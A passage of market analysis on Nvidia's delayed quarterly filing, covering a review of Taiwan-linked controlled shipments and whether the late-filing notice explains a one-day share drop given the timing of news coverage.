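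The notice reportedly also disclosed a review of some controlled shipments involving Taiwan. Of the notice's disclosures, this is the most relevant to the halt, because server makers assemble many of their machines in Taiwan before sending them to Southeast Asia. It does not establish that the reviewed shipments went to Southeast Asia or that anyone broke the law. If the review found unlicensed shipments, Nvidia could face penalties in addition to any lost sales and would have more reason to release stopped orders slowly.

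The timing of the coverage makes it doubtful that the notice caused the 7.81 per cent fall that day. Bomey's *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* (2026) appeared at 5.18 p.m. and MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) at 6.08 p.m., both after the New York market's 4 p.m. close. The phrase "falls further" in the second headline also suggests that the shares had already dropped before investors saw the notice.

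Investors may have sold because they expected bad news. The deadline was hours away, and an accounting expert told MarketWatch that "the material weakness was expected". Huang's testimony the day before and the wider fall in AI shares are other likely causes. By 4 December the halt had been public for eight days, so it is unlikely to have caused that day's sudden drop unless investors had just learned something new about it.

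Nvidia said it would file its quarterly report within the five extra days the regulator allows for late reports, which makes the new deadline 9 December. The report normally has sections on risks and sales by region, so Nvidia could use it to describe the effect of the November rule and say whether it has received any licences.
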